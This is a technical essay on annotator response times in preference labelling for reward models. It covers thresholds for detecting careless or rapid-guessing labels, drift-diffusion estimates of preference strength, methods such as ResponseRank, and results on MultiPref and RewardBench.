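Suppose the two answers in a comparison have 300 words each and the annotator reads 250 words a minute. Reading both takes 144 seconds, not counting the user's question or any time to decide. An annotator who submits a label after 10 seconds has had time to read about 42 words at that speed. *THERIF* (2023), a study of text formatting and readability, discarded reading speeds above 650 words a minute as possible skimming. Even at 650 words a minute, the two answers take 55 seconds to read, so an annotator who took 10 seconds skimmed them at best.

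The board-game record in the sample log is only just above the same limit, at 80 words in seven seconds, or about 690 words a minute.

### Choosing a threshold

The easiest rule is a fixed minimum. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), which collected commonsense judgments about duration from crowdworkers, required at least 5 seconds per task. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* gives 3 seconds as a rule of thumb for tests, and *Cross-cultural adjustment to the United States* flagged people who answered survey items in under 2 seconds each. These minimums suit short items, but even the 5-second one would accept a label given after 10 seconds on a 600-word text.

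A developer can also look for the response speed at which answers stop making sense. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* used pairs of opposite items, since people who feel anxious should not also report feeling relaxed. In questionnaires that students completed at 1 second per item or less, the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). This is good evidence of carelessness, but only 44 of 33,626 questionnaires were that fast.

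For chatbot answers, it makes more sense to scale the minimum response time to the length of the text by dividing the number of words by the fastest plausible reading speed. Using the average speed would flag about half of all attentive readers.

Other rules compare annotators with each other. *SLVMEval* (2026) had crowdworkers compare long videos and flagged those who were consistently among the fastest 10% for a type of task. Some workers will be in the fastest 10% even if everyone is careful, so the researchers reviewed workers by hand when several indicators looked bad. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* set its threshold for rapid guessing at 10% of an item's mean response time, capped at 10 seconds.

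DialCrowd 2.0, a toolkit for collecting crowdworkers' judgments of dialogue systems, flags work when the time taken is two standard deviations above or below the other workers' mean. Huynh, Chiang and colleagues (2022) suggest that a very short time may indicate a bot, and a very long one may indicate that the worker is unfamiliar with the task. They report no test of how often the flags are right, and a rough calculation suggests that the rule will rarely catch fast work.

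The trouble is that response times have a long tail on the slow side, which inflates the standard deviation. Suppose attentive annotators take a median of 144 seconds on the 600-word comparison, and the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their mean time is then 163 seconds and the standard deviation is 87 seconds. Two standard deviations below the mean is −11 seconds, so no label could ever be fast enough to earn a flag. In general, if s is the standard deviation of the log times,

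$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{e^{s^2}-1}$$

and the lower limit drops below zero once s exceeds 0.47. This is a realistic value. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, estimated 0.5 for real attempts in a vocabulary test that 6,664 students took.

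Analysing the logarithms of the response times fixes this. On a log scale, the step from 10 to 20 seconds is as big as the step from 100 to 200, and the distribution is usually much closer to a bell curve. Two standard deviations below the middle is then 53 seconds. The table applies the different rules to the same comparison.

| Rule | Flags labels faster than |
|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | 5 seconds |
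| 10% of the mean time, at most 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | never |
| Two standard deviations below the mean of the log times | 53 seconds |
| 650 words a minute | 55 seconds |

None of these rules allows for differences between annotators. To set a personal cut-off, the developer can model the logarithm of each response time as the sum of the annotator's usual pace, the demands of the item and a remainder, then flag labels with a very low remainder. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) fitted this kind of model to video labelling, but to measure the time saved by AI suggestions, not to catch careless work. A personal cut-off avoids flagging people just because they usually read fast, and it can also detect when a slow reader starts to rush. It misses anyone who rushes through everything, because the model treats rushing as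 their usual pace.

### Separating rapid guesses from real attempts

Researchers who study school tests have worked on this problem for nearly thirty years. When a test doesn't count towards a grade, some students click through it without trying, which the researchers call rapid guessing. On average, about 10% of answers in such tests are rapid guesses.

Instead of choosing a threshold in advance, a mixture model assumes that the log times come from two overlapping bell curves, one for rapid guesses (R) and one for engaged answers (E):

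$$f(\log t) = \lambda\,N(\mu_R,\sigma_R^2) + (1-\lambda)\,N(\mu_E,\sigma_E^2)$$

Here λ is the share of rapid guesses. Software fits λ and the two means and spreads to the recorded times. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a label with a given time was a rapid guess is the height of the first term at that time divided by the height of the whole curve.

Suppose 10% of labels on the 600-word comparison are rapid guesses with a median time of 10 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6, and the rest are real attempts as before. A 20-second label then has a 99% chance of being a rapid guess, a 30-second label 70% and a 40-second label 15%. At about 33 seconds, a label is equally likely to be a rapid guess or a real attempt. A developer can set a cut-off there or keep the probability for each label. In *Accounting for careless and insufficient effort responding in large-scale survey data*,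 Ulitzsch, Shin and Lüdtke (2023) prefer to keep the probabilities. They convert the time spent on each survey screen into weights because any single cut-off is arbitrary and hides the uncertainty.

Holopainen and colleagues tested five ways of setting response-time thresholds on simulated data, where they knew which answers were guesses. The most dependable method fitted a mixture model to the response times and put the threshold at the lowest point between the two peaks. When 10% of answers were rapid guesses and most guessers didn't glance at the question, this method misclassified 1.8% of all answers. When guessers typically glanced first, it misclassified 6.7%.

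The second figure is worse than it looks because nearly all the errors were guesses that the method missed, and it caught only about a third of the guesses. Even the best possible threshold missed more than half, because many of the simulated guesses took as long as real attempts. The researchers concede that their simulation may have made guesses slow too often. The method wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of all answers. A fast-answer flag is therefore usually right, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the annotator tried.

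Misclassification was more common with real people. In the team's earlier study of two-choice vocabulary questions, threshold methods misclassified 8.0% to 16.4% of answers. The researchers had no direct record of who was guessing, so they used each student's speed on a simple reaction task to define a rapid guess.

This check is also harder to apply to preference labels, because a chatbot comparison may get only one to five labels, whereas the simulations had 500 or 2,500 answers to each question. The developer therefore has to pool many comparisons, and if half of them are short and half long, the times can form two peaks even if nobody guessed. Dividing each time by the number of words reduces this problem. Holopainen and colleagues also recommend checking that two curves fit better than one, and that the faster group is small, perhaps no more than 20% of answers.

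Another method uses accuracy as well as response time. The researcher starts with the fastest answers, adds progressively slower ones, and tracks the share that is correct. The threshold is the last response time at which this share crosses the level expected from guessing, which is 50% for two options. The method works only on questions with known answers. It also produced a plausible-looking but false threshold 13.6% of the time in simulations without any rapid guessing, compared with less than 0.1% for the mixture method.

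*Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026), by the same team, proposes a method that doesn't need correct answers. It tries each possible response-time threshold and keeps the one where knowing whether an answer was fast or slow reveals the most about which option the person chose. In a chatbot comparison, it might pick 15 seconds because annotators choose the left answer 80% of the time when they respond faster than that and 50% of the time otherwise. But the method can't separate careless annotators from careful ones if the careless ones click left and right equally often, because careful annotators do the same when the answers' positions are shuffled.

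### Careless answers in surveys

Survey research offers a more direct test, because experimenters can tell people to be careless. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, had 357 Swiss conscripts watch a five-minute video of a man presenting himself and then rate his personality on 60 items. They told some to answer carefully, some to answer carelessly throughout, and some to answer carelessly on the last third of the items. They also told the careless groups to finish as quickly as possible without getting caught.

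Average time per item worked well for distinguishing people who were careless throughout from careful ones, with an area under the curve of 0.87 (0.5 is chance). For people who were careless only on the last third, the area fell to 0.68. In a later experiment where people rated themselves, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68. Averaging probably explains part of the drop. If someone takes 6 seconds per item for two thirds of a survey and 2 seconds for the rest, their average is 4.7 seconds, and a careful but brisk person could easily have the same average. Goldammer and colleagues advise caution with averages of raw times and suggest that times for individual items might work better.

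These results may overstate how well response time detects inattention, because the careless participants were following instructions to hurry. Annotators whose minds wander may not answer quickly.

### Idle tabs and interruptions

An annotator who took 25 minutes to label one item probably stopped to do something else. One such time can distort an annotator's average, so researchers often remove or cap extreme values. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, used a common rule based on quartiles. They found the range containing the middle half of the times, then dropped any trial whose time was above the top of that range by more than 1.5 times its width. This removed 7% of trials, and their conclusions were the same with those trials included.

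Applying the rule to raw times also removes labels that were slow but uninterrupted, which penalizes slow readers. For the attentive annotators in the 600-word example, the limit would be about 350 seconds, and almost 4% of their labels would take longer than that without any interruption. Applying the rule to log times raises the limit to 555 seconds and reduces the share removed to about 0.3%.

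An interface can also record how long the comparison was in view, using a second clock that pauses when the annotator switches tabs. Pausing the clock whenever the mouse is still would be a mistake, because people often read without moving it. If the time is unusable, the developer can treat it as missing and keep the label, since someone who answers the door halfway through a comparison may still judge it well.

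### Timing in judgments of AI output

For *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) collected 1,999 comparisons of opinion pieces about remote work from 251 judges. All the writers had access to the same chatbot, but Tabach had warned one writer in each pair that software would check the piece for AI text. The judges, who knew none of this, were asked to pick the piece "written by a human". They picked the unwarned writer 45.9% of the time overall, slightly below chance. They picked the unwarned writer in 51.6% of the fastest quarter of answers, all given in under 10.6 seconds, and in 43% to 45% of each slower quarter.

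The interface made judges wait ten seconds before choosing, and the fastest quarter clicked within about half a second after that. Reading the two 150-word previews they were shown would take 72 seconds at 250 words a minute. When Tabach dropped every answer under 12 seconds, the overall figure moved from 45.9% to 43.5%, further from chance.

The fast answers were near chance, as one would expect if the fast judges were mostly guessing. But neither piece was the correct choice, because both writers had AI help, so the result means only that the fast answers didn't follow the slight preference found in the slower ones. Each judge gave about eight answers, so a few hasty judges could account for a good part of the difference.

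Shahriari and colleagues found that annotators can speed up without becoming less accurate. Their participants had half an hour to check AI-written descriptions of up to 100 video clips. Depending on their group, they answered yes or no, marked incorrect words, corrected incorrect words or wrote free text. The researchers divided each response time by the clip's length and the number of parts in the description, and scored how many parts the participant handled correctly. They excluded 13 people with average scores below 60%, leaving 136 in the final analysis.

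Response times fell most between the first and second quarters of the session, but quality stayed about the same until the last quarter, so the early speed-up looks like practice. A developer who set a response-time threshold from the first 25 items would risk flagging people who had learned the task. Free text had the highest quality for the first three quarters, but in the last quarter its response times and quality both dropped, and its quality fell below that of marking or correcting words. Faster responses late in a session can therefore reflect fading effort.

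The minimum response time also has to suit the input method. Yes-or-no answers were much faster than typed corrections because they require less work, so a single minimum for both would mostly flag people for using the easier form.

In Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues' *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), speed had no visible link to agreement. Three native speakers labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The median gap between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and agreement also declined over the project. But the annotators sped up most while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their pace had levelled off. Gaps were almost the same for tweets on which all three annotators agreed as for those on which they all differed.

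Agreement may be a poor measure of care in this case. When all three annotators labelled a tweet within the same minute, their agreement was almost perfect (0.98 out of a maximum of 1), compared with 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. The researchers link this to scheduling and academic pressure. Annotators who sat together and talked would produce the same pattern, and their agreement would then be little evidence of how carefully each one worked.

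### Fast experts and slow guessers

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a fast annotator who was probably careful. Seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on several qualities. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest, an English major and professional reader, must have read at least 500 words a minute if they read everything. A threshold based on 250 words a minute would have flagged most of this person's work, while one based on 650 would have accepted their typical pair.

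The researchers kept the data, partly because the annotator's pace was steady and partly because removing this annotator changed the overall results by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as removing some slower annotators. Neither reason is very strong, since a person who always skims also has a steady pace, and one random clicker among seven would barely move an average. The annotator's choices are more reassuring. In one set of 20 pairs, the annotator preferred the same model's story 16 times, and random clicking would favour that model 16 or more times in less than 1% of such sets. This makes pure guessing unlikely, though the annotator could still have relied on a quick habit, such as choosing the more ornate story.

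Annotators may also be fast because the item is easy, because they strongly prefer one answer, or because they had assistance. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, showing people AI-generated labels before they started cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds per video. They may have worked just as carefully with less to do, or they may have accepted the labels without checking them.

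Slow labels are at least as ambiguous as fast ones. The annotator may be weighing a close call, struggling with the language, confused by the instructions or away from the screen. Annotators who know about a minimum time can wait until it passes, and a locked button like Tabach's makes everyone wait but doesn't ensure that they read.

A response time can thus rule out a full reading, but it can't confirm one. An annotator who spends 10 seconds on two answers totaling 600 words can't have read both in full, though the label may still be right, if only by luck. If the annotator spends 144 seconds, the developer knows only that the answers were open for long enough to read.

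## Response time as a measure of preference strength

A fast label can also mean that one answer was obviously better. If annotators choose faster when their preference is stronger, response times could show how much better they find the chosen answer, which a plain label doesn't record. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. A skip looks the same whether the customer mildly dislikes the product or hates it, but the customer may skip a hated product more quickly.

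Preference strength can also help a reward model rank two options that nobody has compared with each other. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C.

The idea that response time reflects preference strength comes from psychology and economics. People tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) cites work by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer and by Konovalov and Krajbich for this finding.

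### The drift-diffusion model

Most methods for turning times into preference strengths use the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 in a theory of memory. It describes one comparison in three steps:

1. The annotator reads the two answers. The time this takes, plus the time needed to click, is the non-decision time, t_nd.
2. The annotator weighs the evidence. The running total starts at zero, and evidence for A pushes it up while evidence for B pushes it down. On average it rises by r per unit of time, where r is A's reward minus B's, but random noise makes it wander.
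3. When the total reaches +a, the annotator chooses A. When it reaches −a, the annotator chooses B.

The total evidence after τ units of decision time is rτ + B(τ), where B(τ) is random noise with variance τ. If the total hits a boundary at time T, the recorded response time is t_nd + T. A higher boundary a represents a more cautious annotator, who wants more evidence before choosing.

These assumptions give the chance of choosing A and the mean decision time:

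$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\,\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

When r is zero, the chance is 50% and the mean time is a².

A developer who ignores response times uses only the left-hand formula, which is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward difference multiplied by 2a. The developer can therefore estimate only the product of caution and preference strength. An annotator with a = 1 and r = 1 picks A 88% of the time, and so does one with a = 2 and r = 0.5. But the more cautious annotator takes four times as long on average, so the developer can use response times to distinguish them.

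The table gives the model's predictions for a = 1, so one unit of time is the average time needed to decide between two equally good answers. If that decision takes 20 seconds of thought on average, the model predicts an average of 9.6 seconds for r = 2 and 6.6 seconds for r = 3.

| Reward difference r | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time |
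|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.482 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.332 | 0.010 | 0.332 |

The last two columns give the Fisher information about r from one comparison. Doubling this information halves the number of comparisons needed for the same precision. The information from the choice alone is 1 − tanh²(r), which soon falls to almost nothing as r increases. The information from the choice and time together happens to equal the mean decision time, which falls much more slowly. At r = 3, one comparison with a recorded time provides about as much information as 34 without one.

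Suppose 100 annotators with identical tastes make the same comparison. At r = 2, about two of them will pick B, and at r = 3 probably none will. A developer who sees 99 or 100 votes for A can't tell whether r is 2 or 3, but could tell easily from the average response times, which would be 0.48 at r = 2 and 0.33 at r = 3, with standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.02.

Response times add no information when the answers are equally good, and little when the preference is weak. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a similar comparison of estimators. This limits the usefulness of response times, because annotators make most of their errors on close comparisons.

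Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that in this model the choice and the response time are independent once r and a are fixed. An annotator who judges the same pair repeatedly will therefore be just as fast, on average, when choosing the worse answer as when choosing the better one. Response times can help to find wrong labels only because they indicate which items were easy.

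Suppose half of a developer's comparisons are close (r = 0.5) and half are clear (r = 3). Annotators with a = 1 then get 73% of the close ones and 99.8% of the clear ones right. By Bayes' rule, a label that took 0.2 units of time has a 94% chance of being right, because it probably came from a clear comparison, while a label that took 1 unit has a 76% chance.

### Dividing choices by times

The two formulas combine into a simple rule. Count a choice of A as Y = 1 and a choice of B as Y = −1. The average of Y is tanh(ar), so

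$$\frac{r}{a} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

If nine of ten people choose A and one chooses B, the choices add up to 9 − 1 = 8. If the ten people spent 5 units of time in total, the estimate of r/a is 8/5, or 1.6.

Li and colleagues introduced this estimator into preference-based bandit problems, in which a program selects comparisons to show people as it searches for the best option. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The program computes the ratio for every comparison shown, then estimates the weights by ordinary linear regression. It repeatedly drops the options with the lowest estimated rewards until one is left.

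They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three real datasets of choices and response times, then tested the estimator on new choices and times simulated from the fitted models. Adding response times made the program pick the wrong option less often. Subtracting the non-decision time made little difference, though the simulations kept this time constant for each person. Since the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, these tests can't show how well the estimator works when people deviate from it.

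Calculating the ratio also requires an average response time for each comparison. Developers often collect only one label per pair of chatbot answers, and a single response time is a very noisy estimate of the average. At r = 2, the mean response time is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.32.

### Correcting errors in the time model

Sawarni and colleagues deal with this by training a model to predict the average time, t(x), from the content of the comparison x. The obvious next step, with a = 1, is to choose the reward difference r(x) that minimises

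$$\big(Y - r(x)\,t(x)\big)^2$$

on average. But any error in the predicted time then goes straight into the reward. If the true reward difference is 2 and the prediction is 20% too low, the estimate comes out at 2.5.

Their solution is to start with a rough reward estimate r̃, for example from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and use it to correct for the gap between the actual and predicted times:

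$$\Big(Y - \big(T - t(x)\big)\,\tilde r(x) - r(x)\,t(x)\Big)^2$$

With enough data, the error in the new estimate is

$$\hat r - r_0 = \frac{(t_0 - t)(r_0 - \tilde r)}{t}$$

where r₀ and t₀ are the true values. The two errors multiply, so if either is zero the result is exactly right, and if both are small the result is very close. In the example above, a rough estimate of 1.8 brings the final answer to 2.05 instead of 2.5. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

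The correction assumes that T is the true decision time, but in practice the developer has to estimate the non-decision time and subtract it from the recorded response time. Sawarni and colleagues argue that an error in this estimate also has only a small, second-order effect, but the algebra doesn't seem to support that. If every decision time is too long by ε, the predictions trained on those times will also be too long by ε. The error then cancels out of T − t(x), so the correction doesn't remove it, and the estimated reward difference becomes r₀t₀/(t₀ + ε). If 0.482 units of reading time were wrongly counted as decision time, a reward difference of 2 would be estimated as 1.

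Their experiments all used simulated response times. In the most realistic one, they took pairs of AI-generated images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, treated an existing model's scores as the true rewards, and generated choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model. Training with the orthogonal loss recovered the scores more accurately than training with the simpler loss or on choices alone.

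In another experiment, on 2,000 comparisons with artificial rewards and a boundary of 1.1, a version of the orthogonal loss for unknown boundaries cut the mean squared error from 17.1 with choices alone to 9.5, while the simpler loss cut it to 11.8. The gains were smaller for the reward given up by picking the worse option, which fell from 0.373 with choices alone to 0.315 with the simpler loss and 0.304 with the orthogonal loss. Most of that reduction came from adding response times, which both losses use.

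### Annotators who want different things

Both methods assume that everyone shares the same rewards. Suppose that 70% of annotators slightly prefer A (r = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B (r = −3). With a = 1, A wins 51% of the votes, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks A slightly above B. Yet the average preference is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.55, which favours B. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because votes don't record that the people who chose B cared more.

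Echenique and colleagues use decision times to recover the average preference, even when each annotator is anonymous and gives only one label. They multiply each choice (1 or −1) by a weight that depends on its decision time, then take the average. They prove that only one smooth weighting gives the correct average for every mixture of preferences. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 4 for a choice made after 0.2 units of time, about 1 after 0.5 units, and 0.16 after 1 unit. In the example, the minority's fast choices of B would outweigh the majority's slower choices of A.

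The weights depend on the boundary, which the developer doesn't know. The researchers assume that all annotators share the same one and estimate it from the fastest answers, since a higher boundary makes very fast answers rarer. For a large number λ,

$$a \approx -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\lambda T_i}\Big)$$

The term for each answer is almost zero unless the answer was very fast. Comparing the results for two values of λ then removes most of the remaining bias.

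In simulations, the error of the Bradley-Terry estimate stopped falling as the sample grew, while the error of the time-based estimate kept falling. Another test used real response times from 98 people, who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later, to estimate the average weights they gave to the size of the reward and the delay. On samples of 5,000 anonymous choices, the time-based estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target (1 is perfect), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry. The angular error was about 3.6 degrees, down from 6.5. This is encouraging, but each decision involved only two amounts and a delay, so people had hardly anything to read.

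It is also unclear whether developers should want this average. It gives more influence to people who decide quickly, on the assumption that they care more. If they are just less cautious, the extra influence is unjustified.

### Ranking times within one annotator

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, avoids most of these assumptions. It assumes only that each annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than their slower ones, so it needs no formula linking response time to preference strength.

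The developer groups the comparisons by annotator and sorts each group, or a small part of it, by response time. The reward model then learns to give the faster comparisons larger reward differences. Suppose one annotator made one choice in 12 seconds and another in 40. Let s₁ be the reward model's lead for the chosen answer in the 12-second comparison, and s₂ its lead in the 40-second one. Training maximises

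$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the 12-second comparison comes first in a ranking by strength. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with no preference, which always comes last, so the formula also rewards the model for agreeing with the labels. Leads of 2 and 1 give a probability of 49%, while leads of 1 and 2 give 22%. For a group with a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so labels without times can go into the same training run.

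ResponseRank uses only the order of each annotator's response times, so doubling all of them changes nothing. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method in simulations, giving annotators very different speeds and training small reward models on 50 comparisons each. When the drift-diffusion model generated the times, accuracy was 76.3% without using response times, 77.7% with ResponseRank and 69.9% when all annotators' times were ranked together. In an idealised setting with no noise in the choices or times, ResponseRank raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.1%.

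They also tried the method on four simulated control tasks, such as making a robot swim, using the true difference in reward as the strength signal. In most cases the reward models were slightly more accurate, but the differences were generally within the margin of error. These tests used no response times, so they are evidence only about whether knowing preference strength helps.

### Adapting to a new person

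*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) applies the same idea to personalisation. A model is given a few comparisons that a new person has made and predicts that person's next choice without further training. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that a simplified one-layer model can't always do this from choices alone, because it would have to undo the curved relationship between rewards and choice probabilities with a fixed linear operation. Dividing average choices by average response times gives a quantity that is linearly related to the rewards.

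This limit comes from the simplified model. With enough varied choices from one person, ordinary logistic regression can recover that person's preferences under the same Bradley-Terry assumptions, so they seem to overstate the limit when they call it fundamental to binary choices.

Still, response times mostly improved the accuracy of GPT-2, a standard language model, in their experiments. With simulated times, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 87.5% on a new group of people unlike those in the training data, but fell from 92.5% to 90.5% on people similar to those in the training data. With real times from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, accuracy on the new group rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model saw 16 examples, and from 58.1% to 60.5% when it saw four.

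### Real annotation times in MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested ResponseRank on real response times, using the MultiPref dataset. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four of its 227 annotators, and records how long each judgment took. To imitate ordinary data collection, the researchers trained on one randomly chosen label per pair. They compared response time with two other signals of preference strength: the annotator's own rating of the preference as slight or clear, and agreement among the pair's four annotators.

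They trained each version 30 times, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and scored the results on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which test reward models on material from outside MultiPref.

| Strength signal | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random rankings | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
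| Inter-annotator agreement | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Ranking by response time scored 5.4 points below Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2 and about the same as ranking at random.

On held-out MultiPref labels, the reward model trained with response times reached 72.4% accuracy, about the same as with random rankings (72.2%). Both beat Bradley-Terry's 70.9%, but Bradley-Terry reached 74.2% when the researchers trained it for two passes over the data instead of three. Learning any ranking seems to have kept the reward model from overfitting the training labels. Without the random rankings for comparison, the researchers could have mistaken the gain over Bradley-Terry for evidence that response times help.

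Using stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The gain may have been small partly because annotators chose "slight" more often than "clear". This left a third of the comparisons without a partner that had a different rating, so they fell back to the Bradley-Terry formula.

ResponseRank gained 3.0 points when it used agreement to rank pairs by preference strength, so it can benefit from a good strength signal. Using agreement as the target probability in ordinary Bradley-Terry training gained only 0.5 points, which could be chance. With agreement rankings, the reward model also matched Bradley-Terry's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement took four labels per pair, so 70% of the pairs required 2.8 times as many labels as Bradley-Terry used. If response times worked as a strength signal,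 they would require far fewer labels.

### Did the extra questions hide the signal?

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's interface obscured the link between response time and preference strength. Besides choosing between two answers, annotators compared them on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, said how strong their preference was, and gave reasons. The recorded time covers all of these steps. An annotator with a clear preference might choose quickly but then spend longer explaining the choice.

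This is plausible, but confirming it would require a separate time for the choice itself. Another problem is that, within a typical annotator's work, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts and only −0.08 with agreement, which the researchers used as a stand-in for true preference strength. If −0.08 is a rank correlation, the faster of two comparisons had more agreement only about 53% of the time. The correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05 among texts of similar length, because part of it came from annotators taking longer and agreeing slightly less on longer texts.

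Agreement between annotators is an imperfect measure of preference strength, because an annotator can have a strong preference where others disagree. Comparing response times with the annotator's own "slight" and "clear" ratings would avoid this problem. However, the reward-model scores don't depend on agreement, and they were no better.

Careless work is another possible cause. When the researchers ranked all the response times together instead of grouping them by annotator, results on held-out MultiPref labels were worse than with random rankings. The researchers suggest that some annotators may be consistently fast and give poor labels, which the method then treats as strong preferences.

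### Reading time in long comparisons

Even with a simpler interface, variation in reading time would obscure differences in decision time. A 600-word comparison takes about 144 seconds to read. If ties take a further 20 seconds to decide, the model predicts that a preference of r = 3 takes three seconds less to decide than one of r = 2. If an annotator's reading time varies by 10% from one text to the next, it adds about 14 seconds of noise. The developer would then need roughly 200 labels at each preference strength for the three-second difference to reach two standard errors.

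Leaving the reading time in the data greatly changes the ratio of choices to times. With 144 seconds of reading included, reward differences of 2 and 3 produce nearly the same estimates, 0.125 and 0.132. The time is then almost constant, so the ratio carries little more information than the choices alone.

Subtracting an estimated reading time may not solve this. In the drift-diffusion model, people finish reading before they start deciding, but with long texts they surely do both at once. If an annotator rejects an answer after its first lines, the short reading time is a sign of a strong preference, and correcting for length could remove part of that signal. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time, which includes reading, may depend on the text in language tasks, whereas researchers often treat it as constant for images.

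### Caution and carelessness

Differences in caution can reverse the relationship between speed and reliability. Suppose two annotators both prefer A with r = 1, but one has a boundary of 1 and the other 0.5. The cautious annotator picks A 88% of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average, while the hasty one picks A 73% of the time and takes 0.23. The hasty annotator is more than three times as fast but more than twice as likely to choose the worse answer.

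If the developer divides choices by times, the hasty annotator's preference looks twice as strong as the cautious one's, because the ratio estimates r/a. If the developer uses choices alone, it looks half as strong. Ranking times within each annotator avoids comparing the two people, but it doesn't help if one person becomes less cautious during a session. Grouping by session too would help with changes from day to day, but the groups would be smaller.

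Inattention is harder to deal with because the drift-diffusion model assumes that people weigh the evidence before answering. In the earlier example, half the comparisons are close and half are clear. Suppose that the items need almost no reading, ties take 20 seconds, and 10% of all labels are random clicks spread evenly over the first eight seconds.

| Decision time | Chance that the label is right, if everyone is attentive | Chance that it is right, with 10% random clicks |
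|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 96% | 52% |
| 4 seconds | 94% | 88% |
| 20 seconds | 76% | 76% |

The most reliable labels are now fairly fast but not extremely fast. A method that treats every faster label as a stronger preference infers the strongest preferences from the labels most likely to be random. A minimum response time would remove the one-second clicks, but not the careless labels that took four seconds.

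Echenique and colleagues' weights make this problem especially serious. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after 0.05 units has a weight of 19. If 5% of labels are one-second clicks on whichever answer is longer, they add 0.95 to the estimated preference for the longer answer, as much as if everyone preferred it strongly enough to choose it 87% of the time. Fast clicks would also distort the estimate of the boundary, which depends mainly on the fastest answers. Clicks that favour neither answer would roughly cancel out in the average but make it much noisier.

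Li and colleagues warn that times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing because workers' focus varies. They suggest using eye-tracking to check attention.

### What a decisive experiment would need

The evidence so far comes mainly from simulations and from real choices that involve little reading, such as those about food and delayed rewards. A better test for language models would have people compare chatbot answers, with one question per screen, and record the time of each choice before asking anything else. It should include both short and long answers. If response times predict preference strength for two-sentence answers but not for two-page ones, reading is probably the problem. If they fail to predict it for both, the main problem is probably something other than reading.

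The experiment would also need a measure of preference strength that is independent of response times. The best way to get one is to have the same annotators repeat some comparisons on different days. Someone who chooses A nine times out of ten has a stronger preference, in the model's sense, than someone who chooses it six times out of ten. Repeats would also allow a direct test of the drift-diffusion model, which predicts that a person's rare choices of the less-preferred answer take as long as their usual choices. Annotators could remember their earlier answers, so the repeats should be well spaced. A few easy gold questions would help separate quick, confident choices from careless ones.

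The last step would be to train reward models on the real response times, on the same times shuffled within each annotator and length group, and on choices alone. The shuffled version is a needed control because random rankings improved some of the MultiPref results. All three versions should be tested on labels from people who didn't label the training data, so that the training annotators' shared habits don't inflate the scores.

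Small gains would take many training runs to detect. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, Bradley-Terry scores on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs. With that much noise, a one-point improvement reaches two standard errors only after about 60 runs of each version.

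## Mouse, scrolling and gaze records

Telemetry, the automatic record of behaviour in the interface, can show how an annotator divided their time between the two answers, which a response time alone doesn't show.

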